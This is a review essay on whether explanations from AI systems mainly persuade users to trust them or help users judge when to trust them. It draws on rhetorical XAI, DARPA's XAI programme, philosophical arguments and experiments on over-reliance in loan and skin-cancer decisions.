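Designers usually think of an explanation as showing how an AI system works. Liu and colleagues argue that it can also persuade people that the system is worth using. Their approach, "Rhetorical XAI", draws on Aristotle's three means of persuasion, which are reasoning (logos), the speaker's credibility (ethos) and the audience's emotions (pathos). These can conflict. In one of their examples, a genuine diamond ring may look fake if the person presenting it is in severe financial hardship.

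A bank could use all three appeals for both purposes, as these invented examples show:

| Appeal | Explaining the refusal | Arguing that the system merits use |
|---|---|---|
| Logos | "Your credit score of 580 counted most against you." | "With $3,000 more income you would have got the loan. Here is a plan for reaching that figure." |
| Ethos | "Your credit score contributed −0.35 to the result." | "Independent experts test our system every year." |
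| Pathos | "We know this is disappointing. Your steady employment counted in your favour." | "You may be closer than you think. Change the figures below and watch your chances improve." |

For logos, Liu and colleagues discuss GamCoach, a tool that tells loan applicants which changes to their finances would improve their chances. On a scale from 1 to 7, users rated it an average of 5.61 for usefulness in finding ways to improve an application and 5.34 for their intention to use it again, compared with 5.17 for helping them understand the model and 4.90 for being easy to understand. Nobody tested whether these differences were statistically significant, but Liu and colleagues take them as a sign that people can use a system effectively without understanding it deeply. If they are right, an explanation can persuade people to use a system by being useful to them, which is fairly harmless as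 long as the advice works.

Appeals to ethos can be more troubling. Liu and colleagues report a study by Ehsan and colleagues, who compared three styles of explanation from an AI agent. Participants consistently rated the agent that gave numbers as more intelligent and reliable, even when they did not clearly understand what the numbers meant. A row of SHAP values could therefore impress a loan applicant who learns nothing from it, and any trust she gained as a result would be manufactured.

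Pathos covers tone, colour and images. In one study that Liu and colleagues review, robotic wording made users more anxious and made the explanations seem less useful, while human-like wording eased their fear. But emotion can also make people more careful. In another study, participants who had just seen an AI system fail were less likely to accept its next advice if it came with an explanation. Liu and colleagues propose that designers could deliberately use such negative feelings to encourage people to scrutinise a system. They found no existing design that explicitly did so, although designers had already used emojis, colours and friendly language to make explanations more appealing.

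That imbalance is some evidence for the persuasion view, because designers who cared equally about trust and caution might be expected to try both. The evidence is not strong, since Liu and colleagues chose studies for relevance without attempting a complete survey, and assigned the appeals by their own judgement. A designer who put numbers in an explanation may have wanted only to be precise.

Liu and colleagues want explanations to support "appropriate trust", and they do not conclude that explanations are merely advertising. They say that an honest case for using a system has to cover the situations in which it is unsuitable. A bank that followed this advice might tell an employee that its credit model performs poorly for self-employed applicants. The employee would then have a reason to check the model's decisions about those applicants and to trust it with others.

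### Persuasion as a stated aim

Designers of recommender systems, which suggest products, films or music, have long discussed persuasion openly. In *Trust Building with Explanation Interfaces* (2006), Pearl Pu and Li Chen studied how explanations could build trust in online shopping advice. Their interface grouped products by their trade-offs against the top recommendation, such as being cheaper but heavier. They reported that this increased trust and made users more inclined to return. The grouping also gave shoppers information about their options, so the same design could both inform and persuade.

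In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) show how common such aims were. They reviewed 217 studies, found through a 2016 search, of recommender systems and other software that gives advice. Their list of purposes for explanations includes persuasiveness, which they define as convincing users "to try or buy", and lists trust separately.

Nunes and Jannach looked for stated purposes in 190 studies that proposed a way of generating explanations or a tool that included them. About 65% of the studies gave a single purpose, and in 11% they found no sentence indicating one. The most common purpose was transparency (explaining how the system works), followed by effectiveness (helping users make good decisions). Fewer studies aimed for persuasiveness, which attracted more interest as e-commerce grew.

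By these counts, persuasion was a recognised aim but not the main one. The counts are less decisive than they look, though, because some researchers who aimed at transparency expected it to produce trust as a side effect. The stated purposes also came mostly from researchers, whose priorities may have differed from those of the companies that later used their methods.

Nunes and Jannach point out that trust is usually not the provider's ultimate goal. They distinguish what the provider wants, how users perceive the system, and what an explanation is supposed to do. For example, an online shop may want customers to come back, which depends on their trusting its recommendations, so it explains how it chooses what to recommend. The explanation's stated purpose is transparency, and the review would classify it that way, although the shop adopted it to get repeat business. But the scheme also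 allows for other goals, including educating users and helping them make better decisions.

Bilgic and Mooney introduced a measure that can help distinguish recommender-system explanations that help users from those that only persuade them. It compares how highly people rate an item based on its explanation with how highly they rate it once they are better informed. If an explanation leads someone to expect a 4.5-star film and they give it 3 stars after watching it, the explanation oversold the film by 1.5 stars. The gap between the ratings should be small if an explanation helps people choose well, but may be large if it only promotes the film.

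Explanations can persuade people without improving their decisions. One study in the review compared a histogram of ratings with 20 other explanations for film recommendations. The histogram was the most persuasive, but the study found no evidence that explanations helped people make better decisions.

People who watch a recommended film at least find out how good it was and can stop following the recommendations, but refused loan applicants have no comparable check because they never get the chance to repay.

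### From "can persuade" to "is for persuading"

The evidence so far suggests that explanations can persuade, and Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) write in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that they can do so without improving anyone's understanding. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems (the "illusion of explanatory depth"). More explanation may therefore make a system seem more trustworthy without helping users understand it better.

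The persuasion view claims that winning trust is the main function of explanations, so showing that they have this effect is not enough to support it. A heart makes a thumping noise that is useful to doctors, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Similarly, an explanation might win trust only as a by-product of helping people understand. Supporters of the view would have to show that providers include or keep explanations because they win trust.

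The two aims would lead a provider to different choices when a good explanation lowers trust. The credit model in the earlier example is right in 80% of cases. Employees without an explanation followed it in 66% of cases, and 66% of their decisions were correct. Suppose an explanation helped them spot mistakes, so that they followed the model 30% of the time when it was wrong, instead of 50%. They would follow it in only 62% of cases overall, but 70% of their decisions would be correct. A provider that selected explanations to increase agreement with its model would drop this one, even though it improved decisions.

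None of the studies above observed a provider making such a choice. Most of the available evidence concerns what people say explanations should do, and much of it suggests aims other than persuasion. Google PAIR, a group at Google that publishes design advice for AI products, tells designers to help users "calibrate their trust", because users should not trust a system completely. Mueller and colleagues also count justified mistrust as a good outcome of an explanation. Such advice shows that a provider can have an aim other than persuasion, but not that its products follow the advice.

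An explanation can have several functions, and the provider's motive determines only one of them, because users have purposes too. Sarkar gives the example of ASSESS MS, a system that helps neurologists assess multiple sclerosis. Neurologists who use magnetic resonance imaging learn its strengths, limits and peculiarities, and they wanted to learn the same things about the AI's predictions. If an explanation helped them do so, that would be part of its function in the clinic, even if the manufacturer had added it to increase sales.

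The argument shows that explanations can persuade users, but not that persuasion is their purpose. Its premises establish that many providers have a motive and an opportunity to choose persuasive explanations. To support its conclusion, it also needs the premise that providers usually choose explanations to increase trust, and evidence of this from their actual decisions.

### Users who never chose the system

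The idea of an exchange fits best where people are free to refuse a service. Someone who distrusts a symptom checker can close the app. If its explanation persuades them to trust it, they get medical advice and the provider gets a user. Even here, "exchange" is a loose description, because people cannot decide to trust something as they decide to pay for it. They instead give the provider their custom, their data or their compliance with its advice, and they get little in return if that advice is wrong.

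A loan applicant, by contrast, asked for a loan but did not choose to have a model assess her. The bank runs the model on her data whether or not she trusts it. If the bank refuses her, trusting the decision does not get her a loan. Approved applicants have little reason to ask for an explanation, so most people who get one have been refused.

A bank employee who works with the model is somewhere in between. The bank chose the model, benefits from it, and may require the employee to use it. But an employee who can overrule the model can make it worthless by ignoring it, as the experienced salespeople did with their tool. The company that sells the model to the bank therefore has a reason to win the employee's trust, even though the employee is not its customer.

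The persuasion view can still cover the applicant if explanations aim to win her acceptance rather than her trust. A bank may want refused applicants not to complain or warn others against it, and perhaps to apply again later. It may also need the public to tolerate automated lending, just as Swamy thinks that schools need the trust of parents and students who never chose the software. An explanation could serve all these ends. But the bank would then gain the applicant's acceptance and give her nothing in exchange except the explanation. If she has any claim to an explanation, it must therefore rest on what the bank owes her because it made a decision about her, rather than on a bargain between them.

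## The case that explanations help users judge when to trust

On the calibration view, an explanation should help people decide whether to depend on an AI system, even if they end up depending on it less. DARPA built its XAI programme around this idea. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that launched the programme, describes the intended user as someone who depends on a system's decisions and so needs to know the reasons for them. One example is an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate. Such software often raises false alarms, which the analyst has to weed out. An explanation that only made the recommendations more convincing would make the false alarms harder to spot.

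DARPA wanted explanations to show users a system's strengths and weaknesses, how it would behave in future and perhaps how to correct its mistakes. In a presentation the following year, the programme's manager, David Gunning (2017), listed questions users have for an AI system, including "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" A bank employee would need answers to these before deciding which of a credit model's recommendations to overrule.

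The programme also planned to test more than whether users liked the explanations. Users would carry out tasks with an explainable system, and a government-appointed evaluator would measure how much the explanations helped them understand and manage it. The evaluator would also test existing machine-learning methods with a basic interface for comparison. The plan allowed that explanations might make users perform worse.

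Some organisations want explanations both to help users judge when to trust a system and to win their trust. Google PAIR's guide advises designers to tell users when a lack of data means they may have to use their own judgement. It also recommends explanations as a way of "building or recovering" trust when a system responds unexpectedly. A provider could follow that second recommendation even if its system deserved to lose the user's trust.

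### Trust in a contract

DARPA's phrase "appropriately trust" does not specify what makes trust appropriate. Jacovi and colleagues say that trust should be warranted, meaning that it comes from the system's ability to keep a particular "contract". A contract is some behaviour that the user explicitly or implicitly expects of the system. A credit model's contract might be to predict defaults.

The explanation a user needs depends on what they are trusting the system to do. A list of SHAP values might help an employee see whether an applicant's age influenced the model, but the employee can learn little from it about how often the model is right.

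Jacovi and colleagues show how an explanation could make even a very poor model useful. Suppose a credit model is right about 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones (the figures are invented). If the bank has equal numbers of each, the model is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. But if an explanation reveals this pattern, an employee can follow the model for salaried applicants and do the opposite for self-employed ones, and would then be right 80% of the time.

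The explanation helps partly by creating distrust. Jacovi and colleagues define distrust as a belief that the system may not keep its contract, which differs from having no opinion about it. An explanation that leads the employee to distrust the model's judgements of self-employed applicants has therefore succeeded.

But explanations produce warranted trust only when the user understands how the model really reasons and that reasoning matches the user's idea of good reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues call this "intrinsic" trust. For example, an employee who knows about lending may recognise that a model weighs debt against income sensibly, while someone who does not know how to assess a loan would gain no intrinsic trust, even from a model simple enough to read in full. However, Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists came to trust models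 without good reason.

Trust can also come from watching how a system performs, which Jacovi and colleagues call "extrinsic" trust. A patient may trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses without understanding any of them. This trust is warranted only if the past cases resemble the ones in which the person will depend on the doctor or the system.

Explanation methods can themselves be unreliable, so *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* proposes that developers of these methods provide contracts specifying when people can and cannot trust an explanation.

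### Understanding through simplification

The calibration view assumes that explanations can give people a real understanding of a system, which critics of post-hoc methods doubt. LIME's linear formula, for example, works differently from the model it explains and sometimes makes different predictions. The critics consider such explanations rationalisations that only give users the impression that they understand.

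One philosophical defence of methods for explaining AI decisions compares them with idealised models in science. On this account, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation of it and can use the information it gives about the causes, even if the explanation is not accurate in every respect. For example, the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, assumes that gas molecules do not interact. They do, but students who learn the law still understand something about gases.

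According to this defence, such inaccuracies can help people understand a model by making it simple enough to follow. They also mark some factors as unimportant by setting their effect to zero, and direct attention to the causes that interest the user. LIME does the same when it leaves a loan applicant's minor characteristics out of a list. It can also reveal that a model relies on irrelevant features. In a well-known example, LIME showed that an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Anyone who saw that explanation would have good reason to trust the classifier less.

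The comparison shows that an inaccurate explanation can provide understanding, but not that most explanations do. Physicists know when the ideal gas law becomes unreliable, but a loan applicant who reads a LIME explanation usually doesn't know when that explanation is unreliable. Even if she understands why the model refused her, she may not be able to tell whether it was right.

Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, uses decision theory to argue that an explanation has value only if it improves some specified decision. Suppose a perfectly rational person already had a loan applicant's data and the model's prediction. That person would learn nothing more about whether the applicant will repay from a list of important features, because the list is calculated from that data and prediction. Real people can still benefit from the list because they do not infer everything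 they could from the data.

Hullman and her co-authors therefore recommend checking how much an explanation could improve decisions before testing it on people. Suppose a bank would make the right decision 95% of the time by approving everyone, and the best possible use of each applicant's data would raise this to 96%. An explanation that helped people use the data better could add at most one percentage point, so a disappointing result would be weak evidence that the explanation was bad. Researchers should also check how much the data could add to what people already know.

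### Explanation as a duty

People have a practical reason to want explanations, since explanations help them understand AI decisions. In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) argue that explanations also matter morally because they help people meet their duties to each other when they use AI.

Brand and Nannini start from a small-business owner who asks a bank for a loan and demands that it consider the application on its merits. The owner has a claim to fair treatment, and the bank's employees have a duty to provide it. Drawing on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they hold that such a duty must be reciprocal, meaning that it binds both sides. The owner has to accept that the employee could make the same demand if they changed places.

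Brand and Nannini argue that an AI system cannot take part in such a relationship because it does not justify its actions by moral norms as people do, and lacks the human vulnerability that would let it change places with an applicant. The duty to the applicant therefore stays with the employee, even when a model recommends the decision. To fulfil it, the employee must act on reasons they know and accept. An employee who approves an unexplained recommendation can say only that "the AI said so", and has become an instrument of the system. An explanation gives the employee reasons that they can consider and then adopt or reject.

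This reciprocity is very different from an exchange of trust for a service. A provider that explains itself to win trust has no reason to do so once users trust it anyway, or if they never will, whereas a duty still holds in both cases. The bank would owe the applicant a decision made for good reasons even if she still distrusted it and never applied again. A convincing but false explanation might also win trust, but Brand and Nannini require explanations to represent the system's decision process truthfully. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether post-hoc methods can do this.

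The argument has two limits. It mainly concerns explanations for the employee, so it applies less to fully automated refusals, in which no employee weighs the reasons. Brand and Nannini may also underestimate people's reasons for relying on things they do not understand. A model's good record is a better reason to follow it than "the AI said so". They could reply that the record supports using the model in general but does not give the employee a reason for refusing this particular applicant. That reply seems right where someone can claim to be owed a reason, but it is weak when an employee uses AI to sort the post.

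### Explanation for trust and explanation for confidence

An explanation can reassure people without giving them anything to base a choice on. Pieters (2010), in *Explanation and Trust*, separates reassuring people from informing their choices, using Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust. Luhmann used "trust" more narrowly than most AI researchers do. People have confidence when they rely on something without considering the risks or alternatives, as most do with their electricity supply. They have trust when they weigh the risks and alternatives and decide to rely on it, as when they choose a bank for their savings.

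According to Pieters, explanation for confidence justifies a result without showing how the system works, as when a bank says that independent experts have tested its credit model. Explanation for trust shows how the system works and reveals some of its risks, so that people can compare it with the alternatives. For example, the bank might explain to its employees how the model weighs income and debt, and warn them that it was trained on few self-employed applicants.

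Pieters connected explanation with informed consent. He argued that users share responsibility for relying on a system only if they have received the right kind and amount of information. Too little leaves them unable to judge, and too much can provoke "uninformed dissent". But he also thought that explanations of AI decisions mainly served to give users confidence. He believed users generally wanted to know why a decision was a good one, and asked how the system had reached it only if they suspected a fault. This supports part of the persuasion view, although he was writing about the expert systems of the time.

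Pieters's main example outside AI is electronic voting. Dutch voters had to use whatever method their local authority chose, while voters in British trials could choose between several. He concludes that the Dutch government needed to create confidence and the British government needed to enable trust. He thinks it was sensible for the Dutch government to keep defending its machines after a pressure group challenged their security. The group's research eventually led the Netherlands to abandon electronic voting.

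Anyone who holds the calibration view should reject this conclusion. People who cannot switch systems have at least as much reason to know a system's risks as people who can, because they cannot protect themselves by leaving. A refused loan applicant who receives only reassurance is worse off than a customer who can compare several banks.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers have tried to inform users without pushing them towards a system's answer. One method is "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick, intuitive judgement to make people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. With AI advice, users may have to make their own decision first. A bank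 employee, for example, would record "grant" or "refuse" before seeing the model's recommendation.

Cognitive forcing makes users think through a decision before they accept an AI's advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative AI conversations, concludes from earlier research that this reduced uncritical acceptance of advice more reliably than explanations did, at least in tasks with a single decision. But users often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome, so a provider that chose its design by user satisfaction might drop the measure that best prevented mistakes.

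Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* also reports a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. They did particularly badly with participants who did not much enjoy effortful thinking (a low "need for cognition"), who may most need something to make them stop and think.

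Forcing can also make people more sceptical without making them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) interprets a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as showing that forcing reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. This can happen if people reject more of the system's correct advice as well as more of its wrong advice.

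*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes the design of a newer experiment, in which Bo and colleagues (2025) gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and on estimating numbers from images. The experiment compared three measures: a permanent warning about relying on the model, highlighting of the words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, such measures again reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance.

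A designer could instead vary the explanation according to how much the user trusts the system. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving users explanations that support the AI's answer when their trust is low. The hypothesis is that this will stop them from rejecting good advice, without an equal increase in their acceptance of bad advice. Such a system would choose explanations for their effect on trust, as the persuasion view describes, but its purpose would be to improve users' decisions. Its success would depend on how well it could detect when a user's distrust was mistaken.

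### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller has proposed a more radical change, which he calls "evaluative AI". He objects to systems that "recommend and defend", giving an answer and then arguing for it. An evaluative system presents evidence for and against several possible answers and leaves the decision to the user. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin diagnosis system that rules out unlikely conditions and shows the doctor the evidence for and against each plausible one, such as melanoma or basal cell carcinoma.

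A bank's version might show an employee that steady employment favours granting a loan and that a credit score of 580 counts against it, without recommending a decision. But the designers would still decide which evidence to include and how prominently to show it, so such a system could influence people in subtler ways.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) tested whether the design of AI support changes how people decide. The researchers recruited 320 people in the UK and analysed data from 290. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in a text and, if so, picked out the words that showed it. Each worked under one of five conditions:

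| Condition | What participants received |
|---|---|
| Control | No AI support |
| Recommendation | The AI's yes-or-no answer |
| Recommendation and explanation | The answer, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty |
| Recommendation and exploration | The answer, with a way to explore other interpretations |
| Hypothesis-driven | Evidence and uncertainty to explore, but no answer |

The study used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from their tendency to favour one answer. Let H be the share of texts containing the theme in which a participant finds it, and F the share of texts without the theme in which the participant wrongly reports it. The standard measures are

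d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the participant distinguishes the texts better. A negative c means a tendency to answer yes, and a positive c a tendency to answer no.

An invented example shows why both d′ and c matter. One participant has H = 0.8 and F = 0.4, and another has H = 0.6 and F = 0.2. If half the texts contain the theme, both are right 70% of the time, and both have a d′ of about 1.10. But the first says yes more readily, with a c of about −0.29, compared with +0.29 for the second. The study's title sums up its result as similar performance with a bias that performance alone would hide. In a bank, such a bias could mean refusing more good applicants or approving more bad ones, so removing the recommendation does not by itself show that a design is neutral.

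People may also want recommendations. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compared three kinds of support for urgent medical decisions: no AI, an AI summary of information, and the summary with a recommendation. Participants ranked the summary as more effective than no AI, both with a recommendation (p = 0.03) and without one (p = 0.05). More of them preferred the summary with a recommendation than preferred no AI (p = 0.049). These are opinions and do not show which support led to better decisions. However, a recommendation does not always stop people from thinking, since several participants said they had reconsidered their first decision when a recommendation conflicted with it.

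*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea further, proposing systems in which several models with different sources and styles of reasoning argue about the possible answers. This might make the outcome depend less on a single model's selection of evidence, but the paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the proposal.

### Answers that are cheap to check

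A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. An explanation can make an AI's answer easier to check than to work out if it shows users something they can verify quickly. *AI Watchdog* summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. In a 2024 paper, Fok and Weld argued that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together because they rarely help people verify the answer.

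An explanation may help someone predict what a model will do without helping them judge whether the model is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* therefore introduces a measure of how well a justification helps people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. It finds that improving on this measure requires information suited to the subject and drawn from outside the model.

Newer experiments with language models support this emphasis on checking. Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a think-aloud study and then a large preregistered experiment. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when responses cited sources or when an incorrect explanation contained inconsistencies. An inconsistency gives the reader a sign of an error that a more polished explanation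 might hide.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for checking AI answers: passages retrieved from source documents, and explanations written by a language model. Both helped people check answers more efficiently, with no loss of accuracy or confidence, but they affected reliance and trust differently. With the written explanations, people relied more on answers that combined several pieces of information, perhaps because these answers took more effort to verify. The researchers speculate that people may have preferred to reject an answer when they lacked enough supporting information to check it fully.

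Explanations can also direct users to possible errors. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, contrasts explanations that justify the system's verdict with explanations of why the system is uncertain. Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust*, designed an AI agent that estimates the calories in a meal and shows how confident it is about each ingredient. If the agent is unsure whether it has recognised the sauce, the user knows to check the sauce.

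This approach suits questions whose answers people can look up or see for themselves. A bank employee can check whether the model used an applicant's correct income, but cannot look up whether the applicant will repay the loan. An explanation can therefore make errors in the applicant's data easy to find without making the prediction easier to judge.

### Whether trust needs explanation

Some philosophers argue that people can trust an AI system without any explanation. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) reviews four versions of this argument and finds none conclusive.

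Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only if someone knows which reasons for a decision are acceptable, but that people who know this could write those reasons into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write them down as rules. For example, most people can tell whether somebody drives well but could not fully describe how to drive.

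London compares AI with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and success in trials is what justifies a treatment. Buijsman distinguishes a treatment from the decision to use it. A doctor who cannot explain how aspirin works can still explain why he or she prescribed it, and the role of diagnostic software is more like the doctor's than the drug's.

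Durán and Jongsma argue that belief in an algorithm's output is justified by the reliability of the process that produced it. They add that explanations don't solve the problem of justification, since users would need a further explanation to know whether the first was correct. Buijsman answers that some explanations are correct about part of the algorithm's behaviour without making all of it transparent. For example, if a bank gives the counterfactual explanation that $3,000 more income would have changed the result, someone with access to the model can check by entering the higher income.

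Krishnan argues that other tools can do much of what people expect from explanations. Software can flag unusual cases, and tests of a model's results can reveal discrimination. Buijsman agrees that these tools are valuable, but notes that a warning about an unusual case does not show whether the model handled it sensibly. When a doctor and an AI system disagree, knowing that both used the same symptoms does not settle which is right. When people disagree like this, they usually ask each other for reasons.

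Buijsman does not claim to have proved that AI systems must be explainable, and accepts that whether explanations help people spot mistakes is partly an empirical question. The objections defeat the strong claim that trust always requires an explanation. The calibration view does not depend on that claim, since Jacovi and colleagues accept that trust based on performance can be warranted. But if performance records and warnings helped people judge when to trust a system as much as explanations did, and cost less, there would be little reason to use explanations for this purpose.

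### When full explanation is out of reach

A different objection is that people may have to trust AI systems because nobody can explain them in the time available. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) supports this with a mathematical model in which the explainer must search for a concept the other person already knows and connect a new idea to it. Both people are honest and want the explanation to succeed, but the explainer does not know which concepts they share.

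Let N be the number of concepts the explainer knows, and K the number of these that the other person shares. If the explainer can move freely from any concept to any other, the average number of attempts needed to find a shared one is

N / (K + 1).

An explainer who knows 300 concepts and shares 29 of them with the listener needs 10 attempts on average, while one who shares only 2 needs 100. If the number of shared concepts stays the same, a more knowledgeable explainer needs more attempts. This is a problem for AI systems, which are useful partly because of their wide knowledge.

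Each attempt also takes time, and each failure suggests there is less common ground than the explainer hoped. If every value of K seems equally likely at the start, the first attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of success. The chance falls to 1 in 3 after one failure, 1 in 4 after two and 1 in 5 after three. If the time for an attempt is worth slightly more than a fifth as much as a successful explanation, it makes sense to give up after three failures, even though a shared concept may exist. Truong and colleagues conclude that people must then either reject the system's advice or trust it.

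The model leaves out much of what listeners do in a real conversation. For example, a loan applicant who asks, "I know what a credit score is, but why is mine so low?" tells the explainer where to begin. An explanation can also help someone judge a system without conveying everything about it. A bank employee can learn that a system performs badly for self-employed applicants without learning how it calculates risk.

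Truong and colleagues call trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because people who accept an idea on trust cannot adapt it or apply it independently. They also warn that language models can produce easy but spurious explanations, which may lead people to ask for fewer explanations later. As a remedy, they propose that AI systems build verifiable records of reliability in particular fields, much as calculators have earned trust by giving correct answers. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, trust based on such a record would be extrinsic, and it would be warranted if the record covered cases like the one at hand. An employee who could not follow an explanation of the credit model would then still have evidence about when to rely on the model.

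## What experiments show about explanations and trust

Researchers can test whether explanations persuade or inform by giving two groups the same AI advice and showing only one group an explanation. If explanations mainly persuade, the group that sees them should follow both correct and incorrect advice more often. If they inform, that group should have a wider gap between how often it follows correct advice and how often it follows incorrect advice. People may also ignore explanations, or trust the system less because of them.

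An experiment can show whether explanations help only if it compares explained AI advice with unexplained advice. People often decide better with AI advice than alone, but the advice itself could account for that improvement.

### Explanations and stated trust

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system without observing whether they follow it. Atf and Lewis conducted a meta-analysis of 90 studies on explainability and trust from 2017 to 2024. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation.

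The average correlation between explanations and trust was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. Squaring that figure shows that only about 4% of the variation in trust went with variation in explanations, so most differences in trust had other sources. In one project that Atf and Lewis describe, residents of a district of Vienna helped to create a tool that showed them their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculations did little to increase their trust. They trusted the tool mainly because it was made by researchers rather than a company seeking profit.

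The studies' results also varied widely around the average, and Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation was not due to chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation ranges from roughly 0 to 0.4, depending on the study. Explanations may therefore increase trust noticeably in some settings and hardly at all in others.

A positive correlation between explanations and trust could arise whether explanations persuade users or inform them, because good explanations of good systems should also increase trust. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which builds trust by presenting selected information, from "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. But their definition of trust covers both, so researchers cannot tell from the correlation which one the explanations achieved. To find out, they have to observe what people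 do when the AI is wrong.

### Following right and wrong advice

If explanations work by persuading, more persuasive ones should have a stronger effect. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether people earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether students would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about three-quarters of the time on income and about two-thirds of the time on passing the course. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation the model wrote in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

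Participants followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction (p = .03). The increase for mildly persuasive explanations was just short of significant, and the effect seemed to weaken with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = .44).

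Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at correct and incorrect predictions. Explanations increased reliance on incorrect predictions as much as on correct ones, and in some cases more. This is what one would expect if the persuasion view were right, but the evidence is weaker because they had not planned the analysis in advance. The result also shows that an explanation can lead users to agree with a prediction even if nobody wrote it to persuade them. It therefore supports the persuasion view's claim about the effects of explanations, but not any claim about their providers' intentions.

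A loan experiment measured the same thing more directly. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone. They then saw the advice of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. One group received only the advice, while the others could explore it through one of four interfaces:

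- a dashboard with five types of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals
- a scripted chatbot that offered the same explanations through menus
- an "evaluative" chatbot, inspired by Miller's proposal, that also compared the AI's reasons with the participant's own
- a chatbot built on a language model, which answered typed questions

The table gives the average results for each group.

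| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Evaluative chatbot | Language-model chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Correct first answers kept when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

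All four interfaces made participants agree with the AI significantly more often and made them significantly worse at resisting its mistakes. Only the scripted chatbot significantly improved their use of correct advice. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, so accuracy did not differ significantly, and every group did worse than the AI would have done alone.

People who used the language-model chatbot over-relied on the AI the most. They spent an average of 62 minutes on the experiment, compared with 22 minutes for those who received only the advice, so the result can't be due to a lack of time with the explanations. They were also worse than the other groups given explanations at identifying which features mattered most to the AI. He and colleagues conclude that the dashboard and the chatbots worked as "persuasive technology". They suspect that the interfaces made users overestimate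 how well they understood the AI (the illusion of explanatory depth).

Each participant saw ten cases, and the AI was right in 70% of them, so each person received only about three pieces of wrong advice. The figures for how often participants resisted the AI's mistakes are therefore based on few decisions per person. The participants were also not loan officers, and their errors did not lose a bank any money.

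A much larger medical experiment found a similar pattern among people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of them. The AI gave its prediction and confidence level, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The table shows how much the AI's help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

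| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the areas that influenced the AI | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that raised people's accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, lower accuracy when the AI was wrong means that more people accepted its answer. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation increased agreement with correct predictions by 4.8 points and with incorrect ones by 6.5 points, so the gap between the two agreement rates, r1 and r0, narrowed by 1.7 points.

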